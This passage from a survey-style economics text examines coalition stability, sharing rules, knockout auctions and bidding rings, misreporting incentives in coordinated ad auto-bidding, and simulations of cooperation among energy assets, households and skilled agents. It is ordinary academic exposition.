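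|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.1250 |
| 1 | 0.1253 | 0.1256 |
| 2 | 0.1263 | 0.1275 |
| 3 | 0.1279 | 0.1308 |
| 4 | 0.1302 | 0.1356 |
| 9 | 0.1567 | 0.1965 |
| 10 | 0.1667 | – |

When the coalition has two members, an outsider earns 0.1275 and would earn 0.1279 by joining, so it joins. With three members, an outsider earns 0.1308 and would earn only 0.1302 by joining, so it stays out. The coalition of three is stable, although each member gains only about 2% over the baseline and each outsider gains about 5%. A coalition of all ten would raise everyone's profit by a third, but any member could earn even more, 0.1965, by leaving.

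In this example, the only stable coalition size is three whenever there are at least four firms, so the coalition hardly matters in a large market.

d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that some stable coalition always exists when the number of firms is finite. They start with one member and add firms for as long as an outsider wants to join. When this process stops, nobody else wants to join. The last firm to enter gained by doing so, and since all the firms are identical, no other member would gain by leaving either. The stable coalition may consist of a single firm, however. In the market where firms choose quantities, no coalition of two or more is stable once there are at least three firms.

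### Paying outside options first

When members differ, a coalition may be able to stay together by changing how it divides its earnings. Eyckmans and Finus (2009), in *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, propose to pay each member its outside option first and then divide whatever remains. If a coalition earns V, member i's outside option is oᵢ and the sum of all the outside options is O, then member i receives

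oᵢ + wᵢ(V − O),

where the weights wᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1. This is the compensation argument again, with outside options in place of baselines.

With any choice of weights, the rule therefore prevents individual departures whenever any rule could, which is when V is at least O. Weikard (2009), in *Cartel Stability under an Optimal Sharing Rule*, reaches a similar result and finds that even large coalitions can be stable in a public goods game when the members differ.

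Eyckmans and Finus illustrate their rule with four agents, A, B, C and D. All four together earn 17.67, but their outside options add up to 18.67, so at least one of them will want to leave however they split the earnings. A coalition of A, B and C earns 9, while their outside options add up to only 6.67.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option | 3.33 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 6.67 |
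| Outside options first, the rest split equally | 4.11 | 3.11 | 1.78 | 9.00 |
| Shapley value | 2.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 9.00 |

A would leave under the Shapley value, because it receives 2.33 and could earn 3.33 outside. No coalition in this example is stable under the Shapley value, not even a single agent on its own. If the coalition first pays each member what it could earn outside, A, B and C all stay. D earns 4.33 as an outsider and has no reason to join, since the full coalition can't pay every agent what it could earn outside. The four agents earn 13.33 in total, about 75% of what they could earn together.

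Eyckmans and Finus prove that when cooperation never harms outsiders and benefits some of them, their rule can always stabilize the internally stable coalition with the highest total payoff for members and outsiders combined. If an outsider wanted to join that coalition, the larger coalition would earn more than its members' outside options, so it would also be internally stable. Its members would earn more in total than before and nobody outside it would be worse off, so the smaller coalition could not have had the highest total.

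The agents may still settle on a worse coalition. In the example, A and D also form a stable pair, which leaves all four agents with a total of only 5.33.

Leaving is less tempting if a coalition harms outsiders, as when several countries remove tariffs among themselves but keep them for everyone else. The outside options are then no higher than the baselines. If adding a member also never lowers the combined earnings of that member and the coalition, the coalition can always cover its members' outside options. Eyckmans and Finus show that only the coalition of everyone is stable in this case.

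In practice, the rule needs a good estimate of what each member would get by leaving, which can't be observed while that member stays. It also protects only against members leaving one at a time, not against subgroups leaving together.

The rule also can't create money that the coalition doesn't have. In the three-firm market, V is 0.25 and O is 0.333, so the rule would have to divide a shortfall of 0.083. An outside party could cover the shortfall with a subsidy.

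### Groups that harm their own members

A merger of two of the three firms reduces their joint profit because the third firm produces more. In other cases, forming a group weakens its members' bargaining position. In *Losses Due to Merger*, Cave (1980) credits the first examples involving the core to Robert Aumann's *Disadvantageous monopolies* (1973). Aumann found markets in which traders who combined into a monopoly could do worse than under competition. According to Cave, Andrew Postlewaite and Robert Rosenthal followed in 1974 with an example in which the disadvantage was easier to see.

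For example, suppose two sellers have one item each. One buyer wants two items, another wants one, and each item is worth 1 to either buyer. If the sellers act separately, each gets the full value of 1, because a seller that received less could make a better deal with the buyer who wants one item.

Now suppose the sellers agree to negotiate only as a pair. If the larger buyer offers them 1.2 for both items, they can no longer send just one seller to the smaller buyer. Going there as a pair would earn them at most 1, because the smaller buyer wants only one item. Once the sellers have paired up, any payment to them between 1 and 2 is therefore in the core, including the offer of 1.2. They might still get the full 2, but it is no longer guaranteed, because they can't threaten to sell separately.

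Cave gives an even simpler case, in which three people receive $1 if they all agree on how to split it and nothing otherwise. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of bargaining, each person gets a third. If two of them negotiate as one party, each party gets half, so the pair's combined share falls from 67 cents to 50. Joining gives them no new threat, since each could already block the deal alone, and they now count as one negotiator instead of two.

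In another of Cave's examples, two players earn 2 each when they act separately, and a third player earns 1. The first two could earn 6 in total by cooperating, but without an agreement, each is tempted to undercut the other. Once they agree to maximize their total, they try to earn the 6. The third player anticipates this and switches to a move that raises its own payoff to 2 and cuts the pair's total from 4 to 0, so no transfer between them could make both better off than before.

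An agency could make the same mistake if it used rivals' past bids to calculate the gain from coordination. Rivals may bid differently once they realize that several of the agency's clients are acting together.

### Data exchange between competitors

Coalitions can share data as well as prices or bids. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies firms that can improve their predictions by training on one another's data but compete for the same customers. Each firm can give any fraction of its data to any other firm and still use that data itself.

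In this model, the firms' market shares always add up to 1. Better predictions can move customers from one firm to another but can't increase the total, so data sharing can't benefit every firm at once.

A group breaks away if each of its members can get a larger market share by sharing data only within the group. Tang and colleagues assume that the remaining firms respond by sharing everything among themselves. This response is the worst case for the group because it makes the remaining firms' predictions as good as possible.

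In the simplest version, a firm's accuracy is the amount of data it receives from others, and its market share is proportional to its accuracy. If three firms share everything, each has a third of the market. If two of them leave together, each gets half, because the third firm receives no data and loses all its customers. The third firm can then offer one of them its whole dataset in return for a tenth of that firm's data. If these two exchange data only with each other, the one that accepts gets 91% of the market and the third firm gets 9%, so both gain. The firm left out can then make a similar offer.

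Tang and colleagues prove that with three or more firms, no exchange is stable in this version. In larger markets, the groups that gain by leaving a full exchange contain more than half the firms, since a smaller group would have no more data than its rivals. With ten firms, seven could leave and each raise their share from 10% to 12.5%, while the other three would each fall to about 4.2%.

The result changes if all customers choose the most accurate firm and split equally when there is a tie. Two of the three firms can then share data and hold half the market each. The third can no longer offer either of them a better deal, because to get any customers it would have to match its new partner's accuracy, leaving that partner with at most half the market. Tang and colleagues prove that a stable exchange always exists in this kind of market. They also tested a simple search method on 12 simulated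 firms that each held part of a California housing dataset, and it found a stable exchange in all 30 trials. With randomly generated accuracy functions, it succeeded in 89% of 200 trials.

Requiring each coalition to pool its members' revenue and divide it equally can restore stability when customers don't all choose the most accurate firm. To find a stable arrangement, Tang and colleagues first form the group that would earn the most per member by breaking away, then repeat the process with the remaining firms.

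With three firms, this produces a pair that shares the whole market and a third firm with no customers. The third firm can't lure either member away, because an equal split of a new pair's revenue would give that member no more than the half it already has. With ten firms, seven form a group with 12.5% of the market each, and the other three form a group with about 4.2% each. The arrangement is stable, but the excluded firms are worse off than if nobody had shared data and all firms had equal shares.

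Breakaway groups must also follow the equal-split rule. Otherwise, the third firm could offer one member of the pair 90% of their joint revenue, and the pair would break up again. An agency could enforce an equal split among its own clients, but not among clients that had left.

Another assumption matters less. The simplest version ignores a firm's own data, so a firm that receives nothing from others loses all its customers. If each firm's own dataset counts as much as another firm's, two firms that leave a full exchange get 40% each instead of 50%, and the third keeps 20%. The two firms still gain by leaving, and no exchange among three firms is stable.

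The assumption that the market's size is fixed matters more. Better predictions might attract new customers or lower costs, which would increase the firms' total revenue. If total revenue were at least 50% higher when all three firms shared their datasets than when only two did, an equal split among three would give each firm at least as much as an equal split between two. No pair could then make both members better off by leaving, however it divided its revenue.

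## How sharing rules change what members report

The results for auto-bidders assume that an agency knows what every ad is worth to each client, and the stable divisions assume that members know one another's values. In practice, an agency often has to ask clients for their values, and a client may gain by misreporting them.

Suppose two clients value an item at 10 and 8, and the outside bid is 5. The agency lets the client who reports the higher value bid. If the second client claims a value of 11, it wins the item for 5 and earns 3 instead of nothing. The first client earns nothing instead of 5, so the clients' total gain falls from 5 to 3. The coalition needs a rule that makes false reports like this unprofitable.

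### How a knockout auction works

A knockout auction is an auction among the members that decides who bids for the coalition and what the others get. Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, describe a version run by an outsider, the "ring center":

1. The center pays every member the same fixed amount, P.
2. Each member sends the center a sealed report of what the item is worth to it.
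3. The member with the highest report bids that amount in the real auction, and the others bid zero or stay out.
4. If this member wins, it pays the seller the second-highest bid in the real auction. If the second-highest report is above that price, the winner also pays the center the difference.

If two members honestly report values of 10 and 8 and the outside bid is 5, the first member wins the item and pays 5 to the seller and 3 to the center. That total of 8 is what it would have paid without a coalition. If the second member claims 11, it wins but pays 5 to the seller and 5 to the center, a total of 10 for an item worth 8 to it. If the first member reports 7, it loses an item on which it would have gained 2.

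The members are in effect bidding in a second-price auction that includes the outsiders, so each does best to report its true value whatever the others do. P doesn't affect this, because a member receives it regardless of its report. P is also what a member gains by joining, since the member wins the same items and pays the same total price for them as it would alone.

Graham and Marshall set P at E(δ)/K, which gives each of the K members an equal share of the average saving from coordination. The saving, δ, is the second-highest value in the coalition minus the highest value outside it, or zero if that difference is negative.

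The rule protects the coalition from one dishonest member but not from two who work together. Suppose three members value the item at 10, 8 and 6. The first normally owes the center 3. If the second agrees to report nothing, the second-highest report falls to 6 and the first owes only 1, so the pair has 2 to share. Graham and Marshall note that such subgroups occur but leave them for future work.

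The seller can also respond by raising the reserve price. Graham and Marshall prove that the best reserve rises with the size of the coalition. If two bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the seller values the item at nothing, the best reserve is 0.5 when they compete and about 0.577 when they collude. Each bidder earns 0.083 on average when they compete and 0.077 when they collude, so both would be better off if they could convince the seller that they were competing. With uniform values and a coalition of all bidders, members earn more by colluding once there are at least five of them, even with the higher reserve.

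### Balancing the books

The center breaks even only on average. Suppose two members have uniform values between 0 and 1, and there are no outsiders and no reserve price, so the coalition gets the item for free. The lower value averages 1/3, so P is 1/6. If the values are 0.9 and 0.3, the center pays out 0.333 and collects 0.3. If they are 0.9 and 0.6, it makes a profit of 0.267.

If a coalition has no center to absorb these differences, the winner can pay the loser directly. *Bidding rings and the winner's curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2008) analyzes a knockout in which the higher bidder gets the right to buy the item and pays its own knockout bid to the other member. In the uniform example, their formula implies that each member bids a third of its value.

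| | Member with 0.9 earns | Other member earns | Center earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center runs the knockout, other value is 0.3 | 0.767 | 0.167 | −0.033 |
| Center runs the knockout, other value is 0.6 | 0.467 | 0.167 | 0.267 |
| Winner pays loser, other value is 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Winner pays loser, other value is 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0 |

The second rule's payments balance in every auction, but the best bid is harder for members to choose. Bidding a third of one's value is best only if the other member does the same, whereas under Graham and Marshall's rule, reporting one's true value is best whatever the others do.

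Hendricks, Porter and Tan also find that a bidder with a high estimate may refuse to join a coalition if the item has a common value, meaning that it is worth the same to everyone but each bidder can only estimate that worth. In their example, bidders competing for an oil lease hold back for fear of winning only because they have overestimated the oil. In a coalition that pools its estimates, members with low estimates no longer have this fear and demand more for standing aside. A member with a high estimate then pays the seller less but the other members more, and can end up worse off than under competition.

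When members differ, the one with the highest knockout bid may not be the one with the highest value. According to Hendricks, McAfee and Williams in *Auctions and Bid Rigging*, George Mailath and Peter Zemsky showed in 1991 that bidders who differ can still choose the member with the highest value to represent them in a second-price auction, with payments among members that always sum to zero. The gains can also be divided so that no subgroup would do better by colluding without the rest, which means the division is in the core.

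A simple way to make the payments balance is to have each member pay the other, instead of a center, what it would owe on average given its own report. In the uniform example, a member that reports x would win with probability x and owe x²/2 on average under Graham and Marshall's rule. With values of 0.9 and 0.3, the first member pays 0.405 and receives 0.045. Each member still does best by reporting honestly, as long as the other does too. With unequal members, the charge for a given report depends on how the other member's values are distributed.

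In *Bidder collusion*, Marshall and Marx (2006) design a knockout that needs no information from the real auction. The member with the highest report pays what a bidder with the second-highest report could expect to earn against the outsiders alone. Every member, including the one who pays, then receives an equal share of the expected payment. Suppose two members face one outsider, with all values uniform between 0 and 1. If the members report 0.8 and 0.6, the member reporting 0.8 pays 0.6²/2 = 0.18, and each receives 1/24, or about 0.042. This rule works even if the center can't control what members bid, because a member that disobeyed the center in a second-price auction would face the same rival bids as before.

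In a first-price auction, the coalition's representative has to lower its bid, so another member can outbid it cheaply. Marshall and Marx show that in such auctions a coalition can't suppress all competition among its members unless it can control their bids. An agency that submits its clients' bids has this control, except when a client also bids through an account elsewhere.

Leyton-Brown, Shoham and Tennenholtz design coalitions for software agents in online auctions in *Bidding Clubs in First-Price Auctions*. Each coalition has a coordinator that must never lose money. The coordinator invites agents to join, and they can decline without penalty. In equilibrium they accept and report their true values, but on average they earn only what they would if no clubs existed, while the coordinators make a profit. A coordinator willing to break even on average could pass this profit on to its members.

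### Payments can raise the total

The agency in Romano and colleagues' work knows its clients' values, so its choice of bids determines the total gain and payments then divide it. When values are private, payments also help the coalition find out who should get the item.

Without payments, a member faces no penalty for a false report, so it would always make whichever report gave it the best chance of winning. The coalition therefore can't use reports to choose the winner. In *Bidding Rings*, McAfee and McMillan (1992) find that a group that can't pay its members can do no better than have them submit identical bids. With one item for sale, every member willing to pay the reserve price bids exactly that, and the seller picks a winner at random.

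With two members, uniform values and a price of zero, a winner chosen at random values the item at 1/2 on average, while the higher of the two values averages 2/3. A knockout with payments therefore raises the total gain by a third over choosing at random. The table also includes independent bidding, in which the member who values the item more wins but pays the seller the lower value.

| | A member with value v expects | Average per member | Total |
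|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bidding | v²/2 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Random choice, no payments | v/2 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Knockout with payments | v²/2 + 1/6 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

Whatever its value, a member expects a higher payoff from the knockout than from a random choice, and at least as high a payoff from a random choice as from independent bidding.

Random choice can be worse than competing when values are very uneven. Competing costs the members money, but it keeps the item from going to a member that hardly wants it. Hendricks and colleagues note in their survey that McAfee and McMillan's result covers a large class of value distributions, but not all. Suppose each of two members values an item at 1 with a 90% chance and at 100 with a 10% chance. Choosing between them at random yields 10.9 on average. If they compete, they earn 99 whenever exactly one of them has the high value, which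 happens 18% of the time, for an average of 17.8.

### Ranking many contracts

A group that can't make payments can do much better when many items are for sale. *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) analyzes such a group of school milk suppliers. The buyer offers many contracts at once, and each firm knows only its own costs. Under Pesendorfer's Ranking Mechanism, each firm ranks the contracts from most to least attractive. The firm that ranks a contract highest becomes its sole bidder, and a coin toss settles ties.

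A firm can no longer claim a strong interest in every contract, because moving one up its list pushes another down. If the other firms rank honestly, it does best by putting the contracts it would earn most from at the top.

Suppose two members rank two items, again with uniform values and a price of zero. Half the time they have different favorites, and each gets an item worth 2/3 to it on average. The other half, they agree on the ranking and toss coins, for an average of 1/2 per item. The overall average is 7/12, or 0.583, so a second item is enough to recover half of what the members lose without payments. For m items, the average is

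2/3 − 1/(6m).

| Items | Average value per item | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.583 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.650 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.665 | 99% |

Pesendorfer proves in general that the average gain per contract approaches the highest possible gain as the number of contracts grows. With more contracts, a contract's position in a firm's ranking gives a more precise estimate of the firm's cost. Some loss remains for any finite number of contracts.

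The theorem requires that a firm's costs on different contracts be independent. If one client values every ad at 10 and another values every ad at 1, their rankings contain no useful information, and each gets about half the ads. With payments, the coalition could give all the ads to the first client and compensate the second. Rankings also depend on what members expect from one another. Pesendorfer describes four firms and two contracts, where two firms rank one contract first and two rank the other first. A firm that prefers the contract it ranked second would reduce its chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/3 by ranking that contract first, so it won't switch if its costs on the two contracts are similar.

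Ads usually come up for sale one at a time, so an agency would have to use future favors instead of a single ranking. Hendricks and colleagues' survey describes a model by Susan Athey and Kyle Bagwell in which two firms repeatedly compete for contracts, and each firm's cost is either high or low. A firm that admits to a high cost gives up the current contract but gets preference later when both firms' costs are equal. These favors don't reduce the group's total profit, since either firm could do the later job at the same cost. If the firms are patient enough, they can earn as much as they could by paying each other.

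When values can fall anywhere in a range, ties almost never occur, so repaying a member with a future favor sometimes means giving an item to someone who doesn't value it most. Still, Aoyagi (2003) shows that sufficiently patient bidders can do better with a rotation that depends on past auctions than with the best fixed rule.

### How sharing the savings inflates reports

If an agency pays members according to how much each one's absence from the auction saves, they have a reason to exaggerate their valuations. Suppose two members value an item at 10 and 6 and the outside bid is 5. The second member's absence saves the first member 1, because the price falls from 6 to 5. If the agency pays the second member half of this saving, that member receives 0.5 for an honest report. If it reports 8 instead, the saving appears to be 3, and its payment rises to 1.5.

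| Second member reports | First member earns | Second member earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | 4.0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 (honest) | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9.9 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 5 |

The total is the same for all three reports, but the first member falls below its baseline if the second reports 8 or more. A guarantee on the total would then hold, but the per-member guarantee would fail. The second member also risks a loss, because it doesn't know the first member's value. If it reports 11, it pays 5 for an item worth 6 to it, then owes the first member 2.5, half of an apparent saving of 5, and so loses 1.5.

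If every member exaggerates, the effect on the total gain depends on whether outsiders are bidding. Suppose there are no outsiders, two members have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the winner pays the loser half of the loser's report. In equilibrium, a member with value v reports 1/3 + 2v/3, so a member that values the item at 0.6 reports 0.733. Reports still rise with values, so the member with the higher value gets the item and the total gain is unaffected.

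When outsiders are also bidding, exaggeration can make the coalition pay too much. If the strongest member values an item at 10 but reports 12, and the outside bid is 11, the coalition pays 11 for an item worth 10 and loses 1. In their survey, Hendricks and colleagues credit Giuseppe Lopomo, Robert Marshall and Leslie Marx with showing that this can happen in ascending-bid auctions when the members don't communicate beforehand and must balance their books every time. A coalition can avoid the problem if either restriction is lifted.

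Graham and Marshall's scheme pays each member the same fixed amount P whatever it reports, so a member can't raise its payment by misreporting. But a member that adds almost nothing gets as much as one that saves the coalition a great deal.

### Members who join only to be paid

A fixed payment attracts agents that have no use for the item. In the uniform example with a price of zero, such an agent can join, report zero and collect the payment P. If the center spreads the same average saving over three members instead of two, P falls from 1/6 to 1/9, and each genuine member's average earnings fall from 0.333 to 0.278. With two such agents, each genuine member's average earnings fall to 0.250, the same as from a random choice without payments. If the center doesn't lower P, it loses 1/6 for each such agent.

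Graham and Marshall's model rules this out by assuming that all members' values come from the same distribution, so everyone is equally useful before the auction. They report that, in practice, coalitions deal with weak members by forming rings within rings. Their example has four members whose values exceed the reserve price by 10, 7, 6 and 2. The first 2 units of value are common to all four, who share them equally. The strongest three share the next 4, the strongest two share the next 1, and the strongest keeps the last 3.

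| Value above the reserve | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2/4 + 4/3 + 1/2 + 3 | 5.33 |
| 7 | 2/4 + 4/3 + 1/2 | 2.33 |
| 6 | 2/4 + 4/3 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 2/4 | 0.50 |

These payoffs are the Shapley value. An agent that honestly reported a value of zero would get nothing and have no reason to join. But Graham and Marshall assume for this example that members know one another's values. If they don't, the weakest member could claim 6 instead of 2 and receive 1.5 instead of 0.5. An agent with no interest in the item could also join and get paid by overstating its value. A fixed payment keeps members honest but doesn't deter agents with no interest in the item from joining.

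An entry test can help if it relies on evidence from before the agent applied. The rings that Graham and Marshall describe invite bidders they expect to be competitive in the main auction, and McAfee and McMillan's group with payments can exclude newcomers. An agency could look at how a client bid on its own before applying. However, a losing bid in a second-price auction costs nothing, so an agent could build a record of high bids in auctions it expected to lose. A record of purchases would cost more to fake because the agent would have to pay for the items.

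A flat entry fee works less well because, under Graham and Marshall's rule, every member gains exactly P by joining, whatever the item is worth to it. A fee high enough to keep out agents that only want P would also leave genuine members with nothing to gain. The agency could instead take a deposit and return it once a member has bought a certain number of ads with its own money. Most advertisers would do this anyway, but an agent that only wanted payments would have to buy ads it couldn't use. However, weak but genuine members might wait a long time to get their deposits back.

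### Misreported budgets

A client can also mislead an agency about its budget. Chen and colleagues study clients with equal budgets and the same distribution of values, and ask whether one client can gain by reporting a smaller budget while the others report theirs truthfully. They don't consider inflated budgets, since a client that overstated its budget might have to spend more than it has.

Under Coordinated Pacing, a client provably can't raise its long-run utility by under-reporting its budget. Under independent pacing, under-reporting never increases the value a client wins, but it can raise the client's utility by reducing what it pays.

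For example, suppose two items are auctioned one after the other, each with an outside bid of 1. A client values each item at 10, while a rival values each at 8 and has a budget of 8. If the client bids 10 both times, it wins both items for 8 each and earns 20 − 16 = 4. If it reports a smaller budget and its program bids only 7 on the first item, the rival wins that item for 7 and has just 1 left. The client then buys the second item for 1 and earns 10 − 1 = 9.

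If the client and its rival coordinate, the client pays only the outside bid, so it can't lower its price by draining the rival's budget. It earns 18 if it bids 10 on both items, but only 9 if it bids 7 on the first, because it loses that item.

It is not known whether a client can gain by under-reporting under Hybrid Coordinated Pacing. Clients pay the outside bid under this rule too, but the internal election still simulates independent bidding, so a client could use up a rival's simulated budget and perhaps win more elections later.

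The hybrid rule may also partly protect against exaggerated values. If a client on a tight budget doubled all its reported values, its imagined spending would rise, and the rule would raise its λ until its election bids returned to their original levels. A client with money to spare could still win more elections by exaggerating.

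## What simulated markets show

Most theorems about auto-bidders establish only that coordination does no harm, or set a minimum for the gain. Simulations can measure the size of the gain and which members get it. In nearly all of them, though, researchers write the rules that members follow, so the results show what a coalition could earn under those rules but not whether its members would accept them.

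### Coordinated auto-bidders

Guan and colleagues compared independent and coordinated bidding in eight settings, with 100 runs of each. Six settings used invented distributions of values, and the other two used prices from iPinYou, a company that released its ad-auction records for a bidding competition. Every member ran a mirror-descent program for 4,000 to 20,000 auctions. The program bids more after a profitable win and less after a loss. The table gives the coalition's totals per auction for six of the settings, with values on a scale from 0 to 1.

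| Members' values | Members | Utility, independent | Utility, coordinated | Value, independent | Value, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 2 | −0.011 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.666 |
| Same distribution | 4 | −0.077 | 0.302 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| Different distributions | 2 | 0.049 | 0.219 | 0.715 | 0.718 |
| Different distributions | 5 | −0.062 | 0.619 | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| iPinYou prices | 4 | −0.040 | 0.155 | 0.620 | 0.928 |
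| iPinYou prices | 5 | −0.065 | 0.172 | 0.608 | 0.958 |

A negative total utility means the members paid more than their ads were worth to them, so at least one of them missed its return target. With iPinYou prices, four members bidding independently won 0.620 of value per auction and paid 0.660, a return of $0.94 per dollar spent. When they coordinated, they won 0.928 and paid 0.773, a return of $1.20 per dollar.

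The second row is the uniform example from the theory, in which four members should eventually win 0.8 of value per auction and keep 0.3 of utility. The simulated coalition matched this almost exactly over just 4,000 auctions. Coordination added little value here because the members had already won 0.774 of a possible 0.8 on their own. Most of the benefit came from lower prices, which cut their spending from 0.851 to 0.498 per auction.

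Guan and colleagues also found that when all members drew values from the same distribution, each gained both utility and value. When the distributions differed, total value still rose, but individual members were not guaranteed to gain any. The third row may show why. Two members together gained only 0.003 of value per auction, so if one gained more than that, the other must have lost. Their total utility rose by 0.170, enough to give the losing member a generous rebate if it had other ads to buy.

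The gains in value are much larger with iPinYou prices, but those runs can't test coalitions of unequal members. The records contain only winning prices, and Guan and colleagues considered them too limited to support a reliable model of how bidders differ. They pooled all the prices and drew every member's value from that pool, so all members again had the same value distribution. They drew the outside bids from the same pool and multiplied each by a random factor between 1 and 2. The prices are more realistic, but the runs don't replay real auctions. Since the pool leaves out losing bids, it probably overstates what a typical ad space was worth to bidders.

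The invented settings are also favorable because they all satisfy the condition on Δ, under which the savings from coordination at least cover the losses from overbidding. A coalition facing stronger outsiders could do worse.

### Members with unequal budgets

Chen and colleagues used the same iPinYou records, about 2.5 million from five advertisers, but kept the advertisers separate. For a coalition of 5, they gave each advertiser's bids to one member. For a coalition of 15, they split each advertiser's bids at random among three members, who therefore shared the same pattern of values. They drew each member's budget at random around a common average. The outside bids were invented and averaged 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran each setting 20 times, with 20,000 auctions per run.

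These simulations measured the members' total utility and each member's own. Coordination raised the total substantially, and by more when budgets were larger. When members bid independently, they mainly used extra money to bid up one another's prices, and their total utility fell toward zero as budgets grew.

Coordinated Pacing, which sends the member with the highest paced bid, earned a slightly higher total than Hybrid Coordinated Pacing, which chooses the representative as independent bidding would. But Coordinated Pacing spread the gains less evenly, and some members did worse than under independent bidding. In a further test with five invented value distributions, Hybrid Coordinated Pacing improved utility for every member, and Coordinated Pacing did so for the vast majority. The two rules performed identically when all members had the same budget and the same distribution of values.

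Chen and colleagues also ran their example of a strong and a weak member 1,000 times. The plain rule again left the weak member with less than it earned on its own. An agency that reported only its total would therefore tend to favor the rule that is worse for its weaker clients.

Each member gained less in the coalition of 15 than in the coalition of 5, because more members shared the same number of ad spaces. This doesn't mean that a coalition of 5 should turn newcomers away, because the simulation of 5 members leaves out the other 10 bidders. In a real market, clients that an agency rejected would probably keep bidding as outsiders.

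The proofs for both rules depend on technical conditions about how spending responds to bids. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the iPinYou data meet these conditions, but the bidding parameters still settled at the levels the theory predicts, so the rules may work in more cases than the proofs cover.

In another simulation, two similar bidders bid independently. Each could spend 0.5 per auction on average, but one reported a budget of only 0.49. Both earned more as a result in each of 100 runs. The bidder that understated its budget won about 0.007 less value per auction but saved more than that on prices, so it gained about 0.003 overall. Its rival gained about 0.006 without doing anything. In effect, the two coordinated slightly without an agreement or an agency.

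### A coalition in which every asset gains

Coalition members in an ad auction inherently conflict, since an ad space that one member wins is lost to the others. The six energy assets in *Multi-Agent Receding Horizon Games Framework for Autonomous Market Participation* have much less conflict, and all of them gained without side payments. They are electrolyzers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. They buy power on PJM, a large electricity market in the eastern United States, at actual prices from a week in July 2024.

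| Asset | Own supply | Profit alone | Profit in coalition | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $561 | $645 | $84 |
| 2 | Solar | $296 | $665 | $369 |
| 3 | Wind | $672 | $827 | $155 |
| 4 | Battery | $266 | $330 | $64 |
| 5 | Solar and battery | $331 | $658 | $327 |
| 6 | Wind and battery | $774 | $846 | $72 |
| Total | | $2,900 | $3,970 | $1,070 |

The gain comes from a market rule that a participant must either stay out or buy at least 100 kW. Suppose an asset needs 125 kW and its solar panels produce 85 kW. It needs only 40 kW from the grid but has to buy 100 kW, so it wastes 60 kW of its own solar power. In a coalition, the minimum applies to the group's combined purchases, so the solar asset can buy 40 kW, or nothing, while the others buy enough to meet the minimum. Wasted renewable power fell by 92% over the week.

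Even asset 1, which has no supply of its own, benefited from this flexibility. A megawatt-hour of electricity makes hydrogen worth $60, so buying power above that price loses money. On its own, the asset had to keep buying at least 100 kW throughout any hour it had committed to, however high the price. In the coalition, it made 82 kg less hydrogen and lost $246 in revenue, but saved $330 on electricity.

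Pooling relaxes the minimum for every asset, so none has to lose for another to gain. Six assets that each buy at least 100 kW also meet the minimum as a group, so each could keep its old purchases under the pooled rule. The simulation also assumes the group is too small to affect market prices, so one asset's purchases don't make power more expensive for the rest.

The study compares only two cases, all six assets acting separately and all six acting together. Smaller groups might do nearly as well, since asset 1 can use up to 250 kW and could often meet the minimum for a solar asset by itself. The two solar assets collect about 65% of the total gain but depend on the other assets to buy power when they are not buying it themselves. If the agents for the other assets detected this, they might ask for a share.

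### Dividing the savings among households

*A Cooperative Game-Theoretic Framework for Real-Time Deviation Settlement in Local Energy Communities* (González-Rueda, Núñez Lugilde and colleagues, 2026) simulates a community of ten households in Amsterdam, using data from one day. It divides the gain from cooperation among them and checks whether any group could do better separately. The members agree a day ahead how much power to trade with one another, but the next day some have more power than they planned and others have less. A household acting alone would sell its extra power to the grid at a low price or buy what it lacks at a high one. The community can instead match surpluses with shortfalls and save the difference between the two prices.

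At one point in the day, some households were short by a total of 3.2 units and others had 4.6 units too many. The grid sold power at 10.95 per unit and bought it at 4.45, so each matched unit saved 6.50, for a total of about 21. González-Rueda and colleagues compared three ways to divide such savings:

- A proportional rule has households trade at the community's internal price. This happened to equal the grid's selling price at that moment, so the households with extra power received the entire saving.
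- The nucleolus looks at how much each group falls short of what it could earn separately, and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. It gave the entire saving to the households that were short, because extra power was plentiful and they could easily have found other partners.
- The Shapley value gave about 60% to the households that were short and 40% to those with extra power.

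Under every rule, no household did worse than it would have alone. The rules differed in how often a household gained and how often a group had a reason to leave. The table covers every time that day when some households were short and others had extra.

| Rule | How often a household gained | Groups with no reason to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 99.6% | About 80% |
| Proportional | 70.8% | 68% |
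| Nucleolus | 30.0% | 100% |

The Shapley value spread the gains most widely, but at each of these times at least one group could have done better by settling separately. The nucleolus prevented this, but it usually left a household exactly as well off as it would have been alone, with little reason to join.

Counting unstable moments probably overstates the risk that members will leave the community. Their contract covers the whole day, and a group that would gain by leaving at one hour might lose at another. A household deciding whether to stay would care more about its total gain over weeks or months, which can't be measured from a single day of data.

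### Choosing a team of skilled agents

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) simulates a system that chooses which of eight agents with different skills to use for each of 500 random tasks. A team's utility is the quality of its work, minus 0.05 for each agent used and minus a penalty for duplicated work. The study measures only the group's total utility. The system keeps adding whichever agent raises quality most, after the duplication penalty, and stops when no remaining agent would add more than the 0.05 deducted for using it.

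| Team | Average size | Share of the best possible utility |
|---|---|---|
| All eight agents | 8.00 | 38.8% |
| Random team | 4.46 | 67.1% |
| Simple procedure | 1.96 | 99.5% |
| Best possible team | 1.97 | 100% |

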